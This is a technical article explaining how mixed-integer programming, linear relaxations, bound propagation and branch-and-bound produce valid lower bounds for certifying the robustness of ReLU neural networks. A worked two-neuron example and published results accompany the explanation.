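# Lower bounds from mixed-integer solvers stopped early in neural network verification

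## Writing a robustness question as a mixed-integer program

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in some set. For many kinds of networks, this task can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi, which is commercial, and the free GNU Linear Programming Kit (GLPK) handle these programs by branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller ones and discards those that cannot contain the minimum. A completed search answers the question exactly, but on larger networks it may take too long to finish. Throughout the search, the solver keeps a lower bound, a number proven to be no greater than the minimum, so a run that stops early still provides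 one. Whether this bound proves anything about the network depends on what the program minimises and on whether its constraints describe the network exactly.

### Robustness in a box

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a function to the result z. The function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

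Tiny changes to an input can flip this prediction. The network is locally robust at a chosen input if no nearby input flips it. The neighbourhood is usually a box in which each coordinate may change by at most ε. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) write this box as the linear constraints −ε ≤ (x − x′)ᵢ ≤ ε. For images, they also keep each pixel within its valid range.

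The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. A digit classifier has nine margins for each image, one for each rival class, and it is robust in the box if the minimum of every margin is positive. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts all questions of this kind into one canonical form. The method appends layers to the network until its output is a single number that is positive wherever the property holds, so the sign of the global minimum determines whether the property holds for every input in the box. For example, to prove that an output y always exceeds −5, it would find the minimum of y + 5. In the paper's small example, y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −2 and 2. The lowest value of y is −4, so y + 5 has a minimum of 1 and the property holds.

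One can also pose the question without an objective to minimise. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, constrain the output to a forbidden set, set the objective to the constant 0, and show that the program has a solution exactly when some allowed input reaches that set. If the solver stops early on this program, we learn only that it had not yet found a solution. If it minimises the margin instead, it produces a lower bound that it raises as it runs and that remains valid when it stops early. The solver does not have to finish the minimisation because, as Bunel and colleagues note, verification does not need the exact minimum.

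### Proven, refuted or undecided

A solver that has run for a while has a lower bound L on m, the true minimum of the margin over the box. It usually also has an incumbent, the best feasible solution found so far, whose value U is an upper bound on m, so L ≤ m ≤ U.

If L is positive, however far below m, every input in the box has a positive margin and the property is proven. If U is negative, the incumbent contains an input for which the rival class outscores the correct one, and the property is false. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which also violates the strict form of the property, but an exact zero in computer arithmetic is weak evidence of a tie. If L is zero or less and U is positive, the question is open. The positive U is not evidence for the property, because any input that the network classifies correctly gives a positive upper bound.

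The annual competition for verification tools sorts results in the same way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A timeout, a crash and an "unknown" all score zero, so a tool that reaches the deadline with a lower bound just under zero gets no points. To check a claimed counterexample, the organisers run the network on the submitted input and ignore the output the tool reported. A claim of "holds" has no comparably quick test, and when tools disagree, it stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

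A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if it decides every instance when given unlimited time. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the exact MILP approach as both sound and complete. Tjeng and colleagues describe incomplete verifiers as reasoning about a set larger than the set of outputs the network can produce, which leaves some true properties undecided. They add that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it resolves only a fraction of the queries, though a longer limit raises that fraction. The verifier stays sound under a time limit because a positive L proves the property however early the run stopped, as long as L is a valid lower bound.

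### One binary variable per ReLU

Everything in the network except the ReLU is already linear, so the encoding has one job, to express y = max(z, 0) with linear constraints and a whole-number variable. Suppose that neuron bounds l and u are known, proven limits with l ≤ z ≤ u over all the allowed inputs, and that l is negative and u positive. Add a binary variable a and require:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
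- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first gives y = 0. The second then gives z ≤ 0, so a can be 0 only for inputs where the ReLU is inactive. The fourth becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which is true anyway.

When a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with the second, this gives y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes z ≤ u, which again already holds. When z = 0, both values of a are allowed and both give y = 0. Gokavarapu (2025) proves the equivalence in both directions in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*: every solution of the constraints has y = max(z, 0), and every z between the bounds, with its correct y, satisfies them for some a.

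The proof extends unit by unit to a whole network, provided that all the bounds are valid. If l and u are looser than necessary, the program still describes the network exactly but may take longer to solve. But if u is smaller than a value that z can reach, the constraints silently exclude real inputs, and the solver may prove a bound that is false for the network.

Some ReLUs do not need the binary variable. When l ≥ 0, the input is never negative, and the single equation y = z replaces the four constraints. When u ≤ 0, the equation is y = 0. These units are called stable. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can take either sign in the box, require the solver to choose between two cases. Stability depends on the box as well as on the weights, and in small boxes most units are stable. Tjeng and colleagues tested a convolutional classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, trained for robustness on MNIST,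 a standard collection of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an average of only 312 of these ReLUs could not be proven stable. The number also depends on training. Two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each had averages of 121 and 546 possibly unstable units.

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, point out that any allowed input extends to a feasible solution of the program, since running the network on it fixes all the other variables (apart from the binary variable of a ReLU whose input is exactly zero). Many other MILPs lack this property, which makes incumbents quick to find. A fast heuristic such as gradient descent can supply good incumbents before the solver starts, but neither running the network nor using such a heuristic provides a lower bound.

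### A network with two ReLUs

A network small enough to solve by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs and two ReLUs, and its output is already a margin:

f(x) = 2.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

The correct class could have the constant score 2.25, and a rival's score could be the sum of the two ReLU terms. The box is centred at (0, 0), where the margin is 2.25, and ε is 1. The property is that f stays positive throughout the box.

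Call the ReLU inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each ranges from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable and each needs a binary variable. With l = −2 and u = 2 the program is:

- minimise 2.25 − y₁ − 0.5·y₂
- subject to −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ z₁, y₁ ≤ 2a₁, y₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − a₁)
- y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ z₂, y₂ ≤ 2a₂, y₂ ≤ z₂ + 2(1 − a₂)
- a₁ and a₂ are 0 or 1

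Fixing the two binary variables cuts the box into four regions, and on each of them f is linear.

| a₁ | a₂ | Region of the box | f on that region | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2.25 | 2.25, everywhere |
| 0 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2.25 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1.25, at (1, −1) |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2.25 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.25, at (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2.25 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 0.25, at (1, 1) |

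The minimum is 0.25, at the corner (1, 1), and the property holds. The last two rows agree because z₂ is zero at that corner, so a₂ may take either value there. A quicker way to find the minimum is to check only the four corners. This works because both ReLU terms enter with a minus sign, which makes f concave, and a concave function on a box has its minimum at a corner. The argument does not apply to most networks, because their ReLU terms have mixed signs and pass through further layers.

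Suppose a solver stops early on this program with a lower bound of −0.25 and has (1, 1) as its incumbent, with value 0.25. The property is true and the incumbent is the exact minimiser, but the lower bound is too low to prove the property; 0.01 would have been enough.

In the same example, an invalid neuron bound makes the solver's answer wrong. If u is set to 1 instead of 2 for the first ReLU, the constraints y₁ ≥ z₁ and y₁ ≤ a₁ exclude every input with x₁ + x₂ > 1, including the corner (1, 1). The program's minimum rises to 0.75, at (1, 0), and a solver would report this value as optimal even though it is not the network's true minimum. If f started from 1.75 instead of 2.25, the true minimum would be −0.25, but the program's minimum would be 0.25, and the solver would appear to have proved robustness.

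A smaller box can remove the need for integer variables. With x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.25, 0.25], both z₁ and z₂ lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both ReLUs are stably active. The function f then equals 2.25 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ on the entire box, and a linear program finds its minimum of 0.625 at (1, 0.25).

### Origins and reach of the encoding

Several groups arrived at this encoding within a few months of each other. In May 2017, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted the "big-M" method, an old integer programming technique that uses a large constant M to switch a constraint on or off. They used one constant per ReLU, with −M in place of l and M in place of u, and they already dropped the binary variable when the sign of z was known. Lomuscio and Maganti followed in June with a single "sufficiently large" M. Fischetti and Jo wrote z as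 the difference y − s of two non-negative numbers and used a binary variable to force one of the two to zero, with separate limits on y and on s. Replacing s by y − z turns their constraints into the four inequalities above. Fischetti and Jo did not claim to be first, since another group had independently proposed a similar model for counting the linear regions of a network.

All these versions are exact, but they differ in how much computation they need. Tjeng and colleagues, who gave the form with l and u, tested this on their own verifier by replacing the two bounds with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. On one MNIST classifier, the mean time to solve the main program rose from 0.08 seconds to 133 seconds. The solver gets its first lower bound from the linear program in which a can take any value between 0 and 1, and a large M weakens that program. In the two-ReLU example the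 choice makes no difference, since −l and u are equal.

The encoding covers networks built from piecewise-linear parts. Fully connected and convolutional layers, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear and need only equations. The same is true of batch normalisation and dropout once training is over. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, needs binary variables to mark which is largest. The encoding does not cover sigmoid and tanh units, though Cheng and colleagues handled the similar arctangent with quadratic approximations that have a known error. A final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, can be left out when the question is which class wins, because they show that one probability is at least α times another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α.

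Network size is the tighter restriction. Vidal and Ferry put the practical limit of such formulations at a few thousand ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues had gone far beyond that with a residual network of 107,496 units, on which their solver ran out of time for only 0.31% of the test images. But that network had been trained for robustness, and they attribute their success on large networks chiefly to the many units that are provably stable, so the number of unstable ReLUs is probably a better guide to what is feasible than the total number. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, relies mainly on its own faster bounding methods, but according to Ladner and colleagues it still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

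## The linear relaxation and faster bounds

The LP relaxation is the linear program that gives a solver its first lower bound. In it, each variable a can take any value from 0 to 1. Solvers can minimise it much faster than the original program. For a ReLU network, it has a simple geometric form, and researchers have found ways to bound its minimum without a general LP solver.

### From a binary variable to a triangle

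Consider one unstable ReLU with input z, output y and neuron bounds l < 0 < u. Two of the four constraints in its encoding limit y from above: y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a). Raising a loosens the first and tightens the second, so y can go highest where the two limits are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The other two constraints, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, do not involve a. In the plane of z and y, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the graph of the ReLU runs along its two lower sides. Any convex region that contains the graph must contain these corners and therefore the whole triangle, so the triangle is the smallest such region. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit this triangle relaxation to a 2017 paper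 by Ruediger Ehlers and prove a corresponding result for other activation functions.

The triangle's upper side is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows y to reach −ul/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, as in the two-ReLU example, this gap is 1. With bounds of −10 and 10 it would be 5, so a needlessly large M weakens the solver's first lower bound.

The minimum of the relaxation is a lower bound on the true minimum, m, because relaxing a program only adds solutions, which can lower the minimum but not raise it. Every input in the box, together with the values the network computes from it, still satisfies all the constraints and has the same margin.

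The running example is f(x) = 2.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the box [−1, 1]², where m = 0.25. Interval arithmetic, which takes the least computation, computes only the range of each quantity. Both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, so f ≥ 2.25 − 2 − 0.5·2 = −0.75. This bound is pessimistic because the first ReLU reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1).

The triangle relaxation keeps the link between each output and its input. Its upper sides are y₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. Both outputs enter f with a minus sign, so f is smallest when both lie on their upper sides:

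f ≥ 2.25 − (0.5z₁ + 1) − 0.5(0.5z₂ + 1) = 0.75 − 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂.

Over the box, the right-hand side reaches its minimum of −0.25 at (1, 1). The triangle relaxation closes half of the gap between −0.75 and 0.25. The property is true, but neither bound proves it.

The missing 0.5 comes from the second ReLU. At (1, 1) the first ReLU has input 2, where the triangle is exact. The second has input 0, where the relaxation sets y₂ to 1 instead of 0, and the weight of 0.5 halves this error. No run of the network produces these values, so the relaxed solution is not a counterexample. Running the network on (1, 1) still gives an upper bound on m. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the branch-and-bound verifier of Bunel and colleagues obtains its upper bounds this way.

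### Any set of multipliers gives a bound

Large linear programs also take time to solve, and an LP run stopped early does not always yield a lower bound. The solver may have found a feasible point of the relaxation but not yet reached the minimum. In the example, x = (0, 0) with y₁ = y₂ = 1 is such a point, and its value is 0.75. That value is not a lower bound, because the true minimum is 0.25.

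A safe bound comes from the constraints. Write the linear program in the general form

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and l ≤ x ≤ u,

where x now lists every variable, including the ReLU outputs, and l and u list their limits. Choose a multiplier of zero or more for each row of A, and call the list of multipliers λ. (Textbooks often write y, which here already stands for a ReLU output.) Let r = c − Aᵀλ, the part of the objective that the weighted rows leave over. Then every feasible x satisfies

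c·x = λ·(Ax) + r·x ≥ b·λ + Σ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).

The inequality holds because λ·(Ax) is at least b·λ when Ax ≥ b and λ ≥ 0, and because each product rᵢxᵢ is smallest at one end of the range of xᵢ. The right-hand side does not depend on x, so it is a lower bound on the minimum. This result is called weak duality, and it holds for every λ ≥ 0, however λ was found. An equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, so its multiplier may have either sign. A variable without a finite limit can make the bound minus infinity when its rᵢ is not zero.

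In the example, the two upper sides are 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − y₁ ≥ −1 and 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − y₂ ≥ −1, and the remaining rows have multipliers of zero. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2. The last column adds the constant 2.25.

| λ | b·λ | Σ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ) | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −3 | −0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | −0.75 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | −1.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
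| (2, 1) | −3 | −2 | −2.75 |

With all multipliers at zero, the formula gives the same bound as interval arithmetic. Multipliers of (1, 0.5) give the minimum of the relaxation, which is the best bound the formula can produce. Multipliers that are too large give a loose bound, but it is still valid.

A dual method is an algorithm that searches for multipliers with a higher bound. It can be stopped after any iteration, and putting the current λ into the formula gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues point out that an algorithm that works on the relaxed program directly does not have this guarantee. A dual method's bound can fall if a step is too long, so an implementation should keep the best value found so far. If run to the end, a dual method reaches the minimum of the relaxed program, because the best dual bound of a feasible and bounded linear program equals its minimum.

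### Bound propagation

In the example, the best multipliers, 1 and 0.5, are the absolute values of the two output weights, so one can read them off the network without any search. Bound propagation does this for networks of any depth. Its best-known versions are CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019).

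The method starts from the output, written as a linear function of the last layer's ReLU outputs, and works backwards:

1. Replace each ReLU output y by a linear function of its input z. If y has a negative coefficient, use the upper side of the triangle. If the coefficient is positive, use a line y ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1.
2. Write each z in terms of the previous layer's outputs and collect the coefficients.
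3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the box. The minimum is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

In the example, both coefficients are negative, so a single pass gives 0.75 − 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂. Its value at the centre is 0.75, the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 1, and ε is 1, so the bound is −0.25. This bound equals the minimum of the LP relaxation and took a few multiplications to compute.

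The neuron bounds that define the triangles come from the same procedure, which treats each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output. For m layers of n neurons each, the total work grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report computing bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. The method needs only one line above and one line below each function, so it also handles the curved tanh, sigmoid and arctan functions, which the exact encoding does not cover. In their tests, computing bounds took about 20% longer with these functions than with ReLUs.

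Bound propagation loses tightness because the triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and the backward pass can use only one line per ReLU. The lower bound on f above didn't use these lines, but an upper bound does, and a verifier would need an upper bound if f fed into another ReLU. Using the lower lines yᵢ ≥ αᵢzᵢ gives f ≤ 2.25 − α₁z₁ − 0.5α₂z₂, whose largest value over the box is 2.25 + 2·max(α₁, 0.5α₂). This bound is 2.25, the true maximum, when both slopes are 0, and 4.25 when both are 1.

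CROWN sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example u = −l, so α is 1 and the bound is a poor 4.25. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper side, here 0.5, and would give a bound of 3.25. Interval arithmetic, the crudest of the three methods, gives the best bound here, 2.25. For this reason, some verifiers run two fast methods and keep the better bound for each neuron.

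CROWN's rule does better than Fast-Lin's on real networks. Zhang and colleagues compared the largest ε each method could certify, averaged over 100 test images with a randomly chosen rival class for each. CROWN's values were 19% to 21% larger on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, but still less than 25 seconds per image.

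### Optimised slopes

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an algorithm can adjust the slopes to improve the bound instead of setting them by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with gradient steps on a graphics processor (GPU), resetting any slope that falls below 0 to 0 and any that rises above 1 to 1. The method is now known as α-CROWN, and like any dual method it can stop after any step with a valid bound. In the example, it would reduce both slopes from 1 towards 0 and lower the upper bound on f from 4.25 to 2.25.

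If the neuron bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the minimum of the LP relaxation, though gradient steps may not find these slopes. If the neuron bounds are updated along with the slopes, α-CROWN can end up above the minimum of the original LP. The neuron bounds of later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones, so improving the slopes also shrinks the later triangles. An LP solver has to take l and u as given, because the program would stop being linear if they were variables. In a run that Xu and colleagues plot, the optimised bound soon overtook that of an LP built on the initial neuron bounds. When they built a new LP on the improved neuron bounds, its minimum was slightly higher than the optimised bound.

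They put the speedup over an LP solver at one to two orders of magnitude per bound. To test this in a complete verifier, they replaced the LP solver in the branch-and-bound method of Bunel and colleagues with the propagation and kept the method's rule for choosing which ReLU to split. On the easiest group of CIFAR-10 properties, where neither version timed out, the average time fell from 522 seconds to 12, although the number of subproblems rose from 585 to 2,589. On their deepest network, with a limit of one hour, the share of properties that timed out fell from 54% to 1.6%. Part of this gain comes from the hardware, since the propagation can bound hundreds of subproblems at once on a GPU, which a standard LP solver cannot use. The propagation cannot detect when several splits contradict each other, so the verifier still calls an LP solver occasionally.

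### Lagrangian decomposition

De Palma and colleagues use a different method to find the same LP minimum. They split the relaxed network into pieces between layers, so that each ReLU's input has two copies, one computed by the preceding linear layer and one entering the ReLU. The method replaces the constraint that the copies be equal with a term in the objective, a multiplier ρ times their difference. Each piece then has a closed-form minimum. For the input box, it occurs at a corner, and for each triangle, it occurs at the best of the three corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

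By weak duality, every choice of ρ gives a valid bound. Each iteration changes ρ in proportion to the difference between the two copies. In the example, ρ starts at (0, 0). Both triangles have their minimum at the corner (2, 2), so the total is −0.75, which is again the interval bound. The inputs do not yet affect the objective, so any point of the box minimises it, and choosing the centre puts the other copies at 0. The copies therefore differ by 2 for each ReLU. A step of one eighth of this difference gives ρ = (0.25, 0.25). The minimum over the first triangle is now −1.5, and the second triangle and the box contribute −0.5 each, so the bound is 2.25 − 2.5 = −0.25. A full-length step to ρ = (2, 2) would have given −9.75. The shorter step reaches the minimum of the relaxation in one iteration, but deep networks need many iterations.

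De Palma and colleagues compared the methods' running times and distances from the LP minimum on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. Interval arithmetic was the fastest, but its bounds were very loose. CROWN took about as long and gave much tighter bounds. Lagrangian decomposition, which started from CROWN's result, came considerably closer to the LP minimum but took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. Gurobi, on four CPU cores, found the exact LP minimum and was by far the slowest.

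They also stopped Gurobi early while it ran the dual simplex method, an LP algorithm whose iterations provide valid multipliers. The bounds became much worse and the running time hardly fell, because each iteration took so long. So a method that can stop at any iteration is useful under a short deadline only if its iterations are fast and the early ones bring the bound close to its final value.

### The limit of relaxing each neuron separately

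All these methods relax each ReLU separately to a convex region, so none can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation with the tightest neuron bounds that such relaxations can provide. Salman and colleagues proved that applying duality to the exact equation y = max(z, 0), instead of to the triangle, gives the same best bound.

They then measured how much the limit matters. Their method LP-ALL solves one linear program for each neuron bound and another for each margin, so it attains the limit exactly. Each program takes about 10 seconds, so running LP-ALL on ten images for a network with 10,000 neurons would take roughly 11 days. They ran the experiments on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of CPU time. For comparison, they also ran LP-GREEDY, a fast method similar to bound propagation, and the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a time limit of 3,600 seconds.

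One experiment estimated the robust error on the MNIST test set, meaning the share of images that the network misclassifies or that some change of at most ε could make it misclassify. Counterexamples give a lower limit on this share. Every image that a method certifies reduces the upper limit. These are results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units:

| Training | ε | Lower limit (MILP) | Upper limit (MILP) | Upper limit (LP-ALL) | Upper limit (LP-GREEDY) |
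|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For a good relaxed bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For a good relaxed bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the network trained on adversarial examples, solving the relaxation exactly reduced the upper limit by about 10 percentage points compared with LP-GREEDY. The MILP runs reduced it by another 27 points, despite leaving 18% of the images undecided at the time limit. They certified 66% of the images, against 38% for LP-ALL. An exact method under a time limit can therefore certify far more images than a relaxation solved to completion, although their computing budgets differed here. For the ordinary network at ε = 0.05, the MILP solver left about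 41% of the images undecided after an hour.

The last two rows differ because the networks' training favored good relaxed bounds. For these networks, the MILP solver finished every image, and LP-ALL came within 3 points of the exact answer. The effect of the limit therefore depends on the network.

A second experiment compared the largest ε that could be certified with the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified value was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it was roughly 1.5 to 2 times smaller. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only ten images per dataset, and some of the difference may be due to attacks missing smaller perturbations that would have succeeded.

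The running example shows the source of this limit. The triangle allows y₂ = 1 at z₂ = 0 because the point (0, 1) lies halfway between (−2, 0) and (2, 2). But z₂ = 0 at the corner (1, 1) of the box, and a corner is not a weighted average of other allowed inputs. A relaxation that uses both inputs together could rule out y₂ = 1 at that corner, but one that uses only the range of z₂ cannot.

α-CROWN does not pass this limit by itself. It can beat an LP built on loose neuron bounds, but LP-ALL's neuron bounds are at least as tight as any that bound propagation can find. Verifiers passed the limit by combining fast bounds with splits, as Xu and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues did, since a ReLU that is fixed as active or inactive no longer needs a triangle. Others add cuts that tie several variables together and so make the relaxation tighter than separate triangles.

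## How branch and bound keeps a valid lower bound

The triangle relaxation of the two-ReLU example has a minimum of −0.25. Better multipliers cannot raise this bound, but branch and bound can raise it by dividing the allowed inputs into smaller sets and relaxing the network separately on each. In *Heuristic and Exact Search in Mixed-Integer Programming*, Gamrath (2018) traces the method to Land and Doig in 1960 and Dakin in 1965.

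### The steps of the search

The solver keeps a list of open subproblems, each with its own lower bound, and an incumbent with value U. At the start, the only open subproblem is the original program, its bound is minus infinity, and U is infinite. The solver then repeats five steps:

1. Choose an open subproblem.
2. Minimise its relaxation. The minimum is a lower bound for this subproblem. If the relaxation has no solution, the subproblem contains no inputs, and the solver discards it.
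3. Look for a feasible point. If every binary variable in the relaxed solution is 0 or 1, that solution is already feasible. If not, a verifier can run the network on the solution's input. A value below U becomes the new U.
4. Discard the subproblem if its lower bound is at least U, because it cannot contain anything better than the incumbent.
5. Otherwise, split it. Pick a ReLU that is still unstable and replace the subproblem with two children, one with the ReLU active (z ≥ 0 and y = z) and one with it inactive (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

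The splits form a tree, so solver manuals call each subproblem a node and the original program the root. The search ends when the list is empty. It must end eventually, because a path down the tree can fix each unstable ReLU only once, and when all are fixed, no triangles remain and the relaxation is exact.

A verifier that needs only the sign of the minimum can start with U at 0 instead of infinity, as Bunel and colleagues suggest. It then discards every subproblem whose lower bound is positive, even one that may contain the minimum, and stops as soon as it finds a negative margin.

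### Why the bound is valid at every moment

Let L₁, …, Lₖ be the bounds of the subproblems that are open at some moment. The overall lower bound is

L = min(U, L₁, …, Lₖ).

To prove that L never exceeds the true minimum m, we need one statement that holds throughout the search: every allowed input either lies in an open subproblem or has a margin of at least U. It holds at the start because the whole box is open. After that, only three kinds of event could make it false, and none of them does:

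- **A split.** Every input in the parent makes z either at least 0 or at most 0, so it lies in at least one of the children.
- **A discard.** The subproblem either contains no inputs or has a lower bound of at least U, in which case every input in it has a margin of at least U.
- **A new incumbent.** U falls, so a margin that was at least the old U is also at least the new one.

Take an input whose margin is exactly m. If it lies in an open subproblem with bound Lᵢ, then m ≥ Lᵢ. Otherwise, m ≥ U. Either way, m ≥ L.

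L also never falls. A split replaces one bound with two that are at least as high, and a discard only removes a bound from the list. A new incumbent lowers U, but U is the margin of a real input, so it cannot drop below m, which is at least L.

While any subproblem is open, L is the lowest open bound, because the solver has already discarded every subproblem with a bound of U or more. When no open subproblems remain, L = U = m. But if the verifier started U at 0 and found no counterexample, the formula gives only L = 0 at the end. The property still holds, since every discarded subproblem was empty or had a positive bound. The smallest of those bounds is a positive lower bound on m, which the verifier can report if it kept a record of it.

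The proof requires each Lᵢ to be a true lower bound and the children to cover their parent. Rounding errors can break the first requirement. If the children left a gap, the minimum could lie in it and the bound could be wrong. Bunel and colleagues also require that the children do not overlap, but the proof does not need this. The two children of a ReLU split both contain the inputs with z = 0, and the bound is still valid. The proof does not depend on how the solver chooses the split, so it also holds if the solver cuts the input box in half.

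### Children the solver has not yet processed

The formula requires a bound for every open subproblem, including children whose relaxations the solver has not yet minimised. Such a child can use its parent's bound, because every input in the child is also in the parent. If no margin in the parent is below −0.25, for example, none in the child is either. *IE418* (Linderoth, 2005), a set of lecture slides, defines the overall bound this way, but for maximisation, so the signs are reversed.

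The bound a child inherits from its parent may be lower than the child's true minimum but never higher. When the solver processes the child, it computes a new bound. If it minimises the child's relaxation exactly, the new bound is at least as high as the parent's. A faster method that stops short of the minimum may return a lower bound, in which case the solver should keep the parent's.

Weak duality leads to the same conclusion. Fixing a binary variable narrows its limits from [0, 1] to a single value. Narrower limits cannot lower b·λ + Σ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ), so the parent's multipliers give the child a bound at least as high as the parent's.

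These multipliers also give the dual simplex method a good starting point for the child's linear program. Gamrath reports that in SCIP, an open-source solver, the method takes an average of 383.7 iterations at the root, 17.0 one level down and 2.4 at depth 22. These averages come from general mixed-integer programs, so they may differ for neural networks.

### A tree for the two-ReLU network

In the running example, f(x) = 2.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]². The root relaxation reaches its minimum, −0.25, at (1, 1). The network outputs 0.25 there, so U = 0.25 from the first step. Suppose the solver splits the first ReLU.

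In the active child, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ = x₁ + x₂. Only the second ReLU still has a triangle, and

f ≥ 2.25 − (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1) = 1.75 − 1.25x₁ − 0.75x₂.

The minimum is again −0.25 at (1, 1). The split did not raise it because the triangle it removed was already exact at that corner.

In the inactive child, y₁ = 0 and f ≥ 1.75 − 0.25(x₁ − x₂). The minimum of this bound is 1.25, at (1, −1). This is more than U, so the solver discards the child.

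The solver then splits the second ReLU in the active child. Both new subproblems have exact relaxations with a minimum of 0.25 at (1, 1). The bound now equals the incumbent's value, and the property is proven.

The table follows the search one relaxation at a time.

| Relaxations solved | Latest subproblem | Its bound | Still open, with inherited bounds | Overall bound L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole box | −0.25 | First active: −0.25; first inactive: −0.25 | −0.25 |
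| 2 | First inactive | 1.25 | First active: −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | First active | −0.25 | Both active: −0.25; first active, second inactive: −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Both active | 0.25 | First active, second inactive: −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | First active, second inactive | 0.25 | None | 0.25 |

After four of the five relaxations, the solver has settled three quarters of the box, but L has not changed since the first. A run stopped at this point would prove no more than the root relaxation did. The overall bound is a minimum, so it rises only when every open subproblem with the lowest bound improves. Work on the others may be necessary for the proof, but it does not raise L. The order of the splits also matters, since splitting the second ReLU first would have proven the property with a single split.

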